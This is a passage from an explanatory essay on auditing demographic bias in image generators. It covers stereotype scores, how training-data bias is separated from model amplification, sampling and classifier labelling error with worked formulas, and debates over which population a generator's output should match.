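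P* is the method's weak point, because nobody collects statistics on most of the traits. Where Dehdashtian and colleagues found no figure, they assumed that half of the group has the trait, reasoning that clothing is a choice. For these traits, the method therefore uses the same equal split it was meant to replace. They made this assumption even for sombreros on Mexicans, so Stable Diffusion 3 scored zero despite putting a sombrero on 17.6 per cent of the Mexicans it depicted. If the true share were 1 per cent, its score would be 16.6 points, and FLUX.1's would rise from 8.6 to 57.6.

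The one-sided score also misses skews that run opposite to the listed stereotype. FLUX.1 drew men in only 31.6 per cent of its pictures of Indians, which also scores zero because the listed stereotype was that Indians are men. The claim that stereotypes are worse for countries with fewer internet users is based on only three countries, which is too few to establish a trend.

### Two gaps in one number

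A comparison with an outside population combines two differences. If M is a group's share of the generated people, T its share of the training images and W its share of the outside population, then

M − W = (M − T) + (T − W)

The first bracket is what the model changed, which the amplification measure for the 62 occupations was designed to isolate. The second is how the training images differ from the world. When the training images are secret, an auditor can measure only the sum of the two.

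*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of the second gap. In August 2020 the researchers collected the top 100 Google Images results for each of 3,495 occupations and social roles, and had three people label each face. On a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), the 685 occupations they could match to US labour statistics averaged 0.08 in the workforce and 0.15 in the images, or 54 and 57.5 per cent men, counting every occupation equally.

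Suppose a model whose training images are secret draws 65 per cent men for the same occupations, 11 points above men's share of the workforce. If its training images resembled Google's results, the data would account for 3.5 of those points and the model for the other 7.5. If 65 per cent of the people in its training images were men, the data would account for all 11. An audit of the model's outputs can't distinguish between these cases, because it would find the same 11-point gap in both.

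The two gaps can also partly cancel, as they do for hairdressers. Women were 79.2 per cent of the hairdressers in Seshadri and colleagues' sample of Stable Diffusion's training images and 97 per cent of those the model drew with the "face" prompt. About 92 per cent of US hair stylists are women. The training images were therefore 12.8 points below the workforce, and the model was 17.8 points above the training images. Comparing the model only with the workforce gives a difference of 5 points, which looks like a mild exaggeration.

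Even an auditor who has the training images must decide which ones to count before dividing a bias between the data and the model. In the invented engineer example, women's share of the generated images is 2.5 points below their share of the workforce. If only images captioned "engineer" count, the data accounts for the whole gap. If all images of engineers count, the data raises women's share by 10 points and the model lowers it by 12.5.

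Google's results can't simply stand in for a secret training set. A search engine ranks the most relevant pictures first, while a training set also includes pictures nobody would click on. The average of 3.5 points is also a poor guide to any one occupation, because surpluses of men in some occupations offset surpluses of women in others. Guilbeault and colleagues still show that an auditor shouldn't assume T equals W. Part of any gap between a generator and the workforce probably existed on the web before anyone trained a model.

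### Sampling error and labelling error

Every audit in this section estimates a share from a limited number of pictures. For n independent images in which a group has the share p, the usual 95 per cent interval is

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 100 images and a share of 30 per cent, the margin is about 9 percentage points, so the model's true share could plausibly be from 21 to 39 per cent. Bloomberg's 300 images per prompt would reduce the margin to about 5 points, and a margin of 3 would take about 900 images. In an audit with 150 prompts, seven or eight of the true shares will lie outside their intervals by chance.

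The formula fails at the extremes. If none of 100 images of flight attendants shows a man, the formula gives a margin of error of zero. But a model that drew men 3 per cent of the time would still produce 100 women in a row about one time in twenty. Bianchi and colleagues' result therefore shows that the model rarely draws men as flight attendants, but doesn't establish that it never does.

More images don't help with labelling errors. An attribute classifier's sensitivity is the share of a group's members that it recognises, and its specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves out. If the true share is p, the classifier reports

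reported share = sensitivity · p + (1 − specificity) · (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity for women labels 20 per cent of the people in a model's pictures as women. The true share is then (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.85, or 17.6 per cent. In 1,000 pictures, that means 176 women, of whom the classifier labels about 159 correctly, and 824 men, of whom it mislabels about 41.

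The error is proportionally largest for rare groups. If only 2 per cent of the people in the images were women, the same classifier would label 6.7 per cent as women, and nearly three-quarters of those would be men. A model that almost never draws a group could therefore appear to draw it only somewhat too rarely.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested this correction on thousands of hand-labelled generated faces. For Stable Diffusion, they used four prompts that began "A photo with the face of". The table shows the percentage of women.

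| End of the prompt | Labels by hand | CLIP's labels | CLIP's labels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an individual" | 18.6 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| "one person" | 22.6 | 24.1 | 23.0 |
| "a human being" | 26.2 | 27.7 | 26.3 |
| "a person" | 54.8 | 55.6 | 54.8 |

The correction removed most of the error each time. However, CLIP's error never reached 2 points, while changing "one person" to "a person" raised the share of women by 32 points. An auditor with a good classifier would gain more from trying several prompts than from correcting the labels.

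The correction matters much more with a weaker classifier. In a hand-labelled set of StyleGAN2 faces, 64.2 per cent were women. A classifier with 86 per cent accuracy gave an estimate of 53.2 per cent, which made a skewed generator look almost balanced. The correction raised the estimate to 63.6 per cent.

Teo and colleagues conclude that some published improvements in fairness are smaller than the measurement error, including one by Choi and colleagues, whose reweighting method OpenAI adapted. The warning is reasonable but probably too harsh, because much of a classifier's error cancels if the same classifier labels the pictures before and after an improvement. In the example above, a true rise of 10 points would appear as a rise of 8.5, so the classifier would understate the improvement.

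The correction needs error rates that hold for the generated images. Teo and colleagues measured CLIP's error rates on real celebrity portraits. These were close enough for gender but may not be for other traits. Dehdashtian and colleagues report that CLIP was right about beards in 83 per cent of celebrity portraits. If it were equally accurate on generated faces, both with and without beards, it would label at most 83 per cent of them as bearded, yet it gave that label to 99.7 per cent of Stable Diffusion 3's images of Iranians.

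Auditing for race is even harder. Teo and colleagues deal only with traits that have two values. With five racial groups, an auditor needs an error rate for every pair of groups. Calculating those rates also requires a correct label for each face, and a generated face has none. Mucher and colleagues could measure only how often Gemini agreed with two people, who also disagreed with each other.

### Which population should a model match?

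Better statistics can reduce these errors, but they can't determine what a model should be compared with. Dehdashtian and colleagues use the true distribution as the standard. This is convincing for turbans, because a picture of Iran in which most people wear one is false, and nobody wants it as an ideal. The argument is weaker for jobs, because some people want images to show who could be an engineer, even if an equal split is false about today's workforce.

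Mucher and colleagues raise the same question about lawyers. About 5 per cent of US lawyers are Black, and a school could reasonably want pictures that match that share or pictures that exceed it. The researchers decline to choose, and say that a demographically accurate model can still reinforce a stereotype.

Some evidence suggests that such pictures affect viewers. Guilbeault and colleagues had 423 Americans search Google for descriptions of occupations and then rate how strongly they associated each occupation with men or women. People who searched for pictures gave more gendered ratings than people who searched for news text, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the occupation "model", the average rating was −0.62 after pictures and −0.32 after text, where −1 means entirely female. The experiment didn't compare skewed pictures with balanced ones, so it can't show how much an equal split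 would weaken the associations.

*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) argues that no single target suits every purpose and proposes letting the user pick one, such as an equal split, US proportions or global proportions. A language model, GPT-4o, looks up the figures and returns them with its sources and a confidence score. The system then writes a separate prompt for each group and divides the pictures by share, so a group with a 20 per cent share gets 10 of 50. If GPT-4o finds no reliable figures, the system aims for an even spread over six skin types.

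The system works fairly well for skin tone. Across ten high-status occupations, such as doctor and chief executive, the two darkest skin types made up less than 2 per cent of the original pictures and 30 per cent after the researchers asked for an equal split, compared with the 33 per cent that an even spread over the six types would give. The researchers measured skin tone, not race, so they can't confirm that a target for racial groups produced the requested groups.

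Two older methods of adding variety did worse than no correction because they made most of the people dark-skinned. Nizam and Davis think this happened because caption writers rarely mention light skin, so the words "light skin" have little effect on the model, while "dark skin" has a strong one. If so, this is the same habit that led caption writers to label female mechanics more often than male ones.

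When users choose the target, they can see it, which is an advantage over a hidden instruction to vary people. But letting users choose also makes misuse easy. The researchers tested targets that gave most or all of the pictures to one group, and they acknowledge that someone could use the system to exclude people. GPT-4o may also supply wrong figures, which would then look like reliable statistics.

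Looking up the figures does not make the choice neutral either. For "a person suspected of a crime", Nizam and Davis reject arrest records because they partly reflect how the police behave, and aim for an even spread of skin tones instead. Yet the system uses workforce figures, which partly reflect how employers behave. A defender could reply that an occupation describes what people do, while an arrest is only an accusation. That distinction is reasonable, but it is a moral judgement that can't be derived from census data.

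Many users will never open such a setting, so they will get the default mix of people. In Nizam and Davis's system, the developers set the default to global proportions where GPT-4o finds statistics and to an even spread of skin tones where it doesn't.
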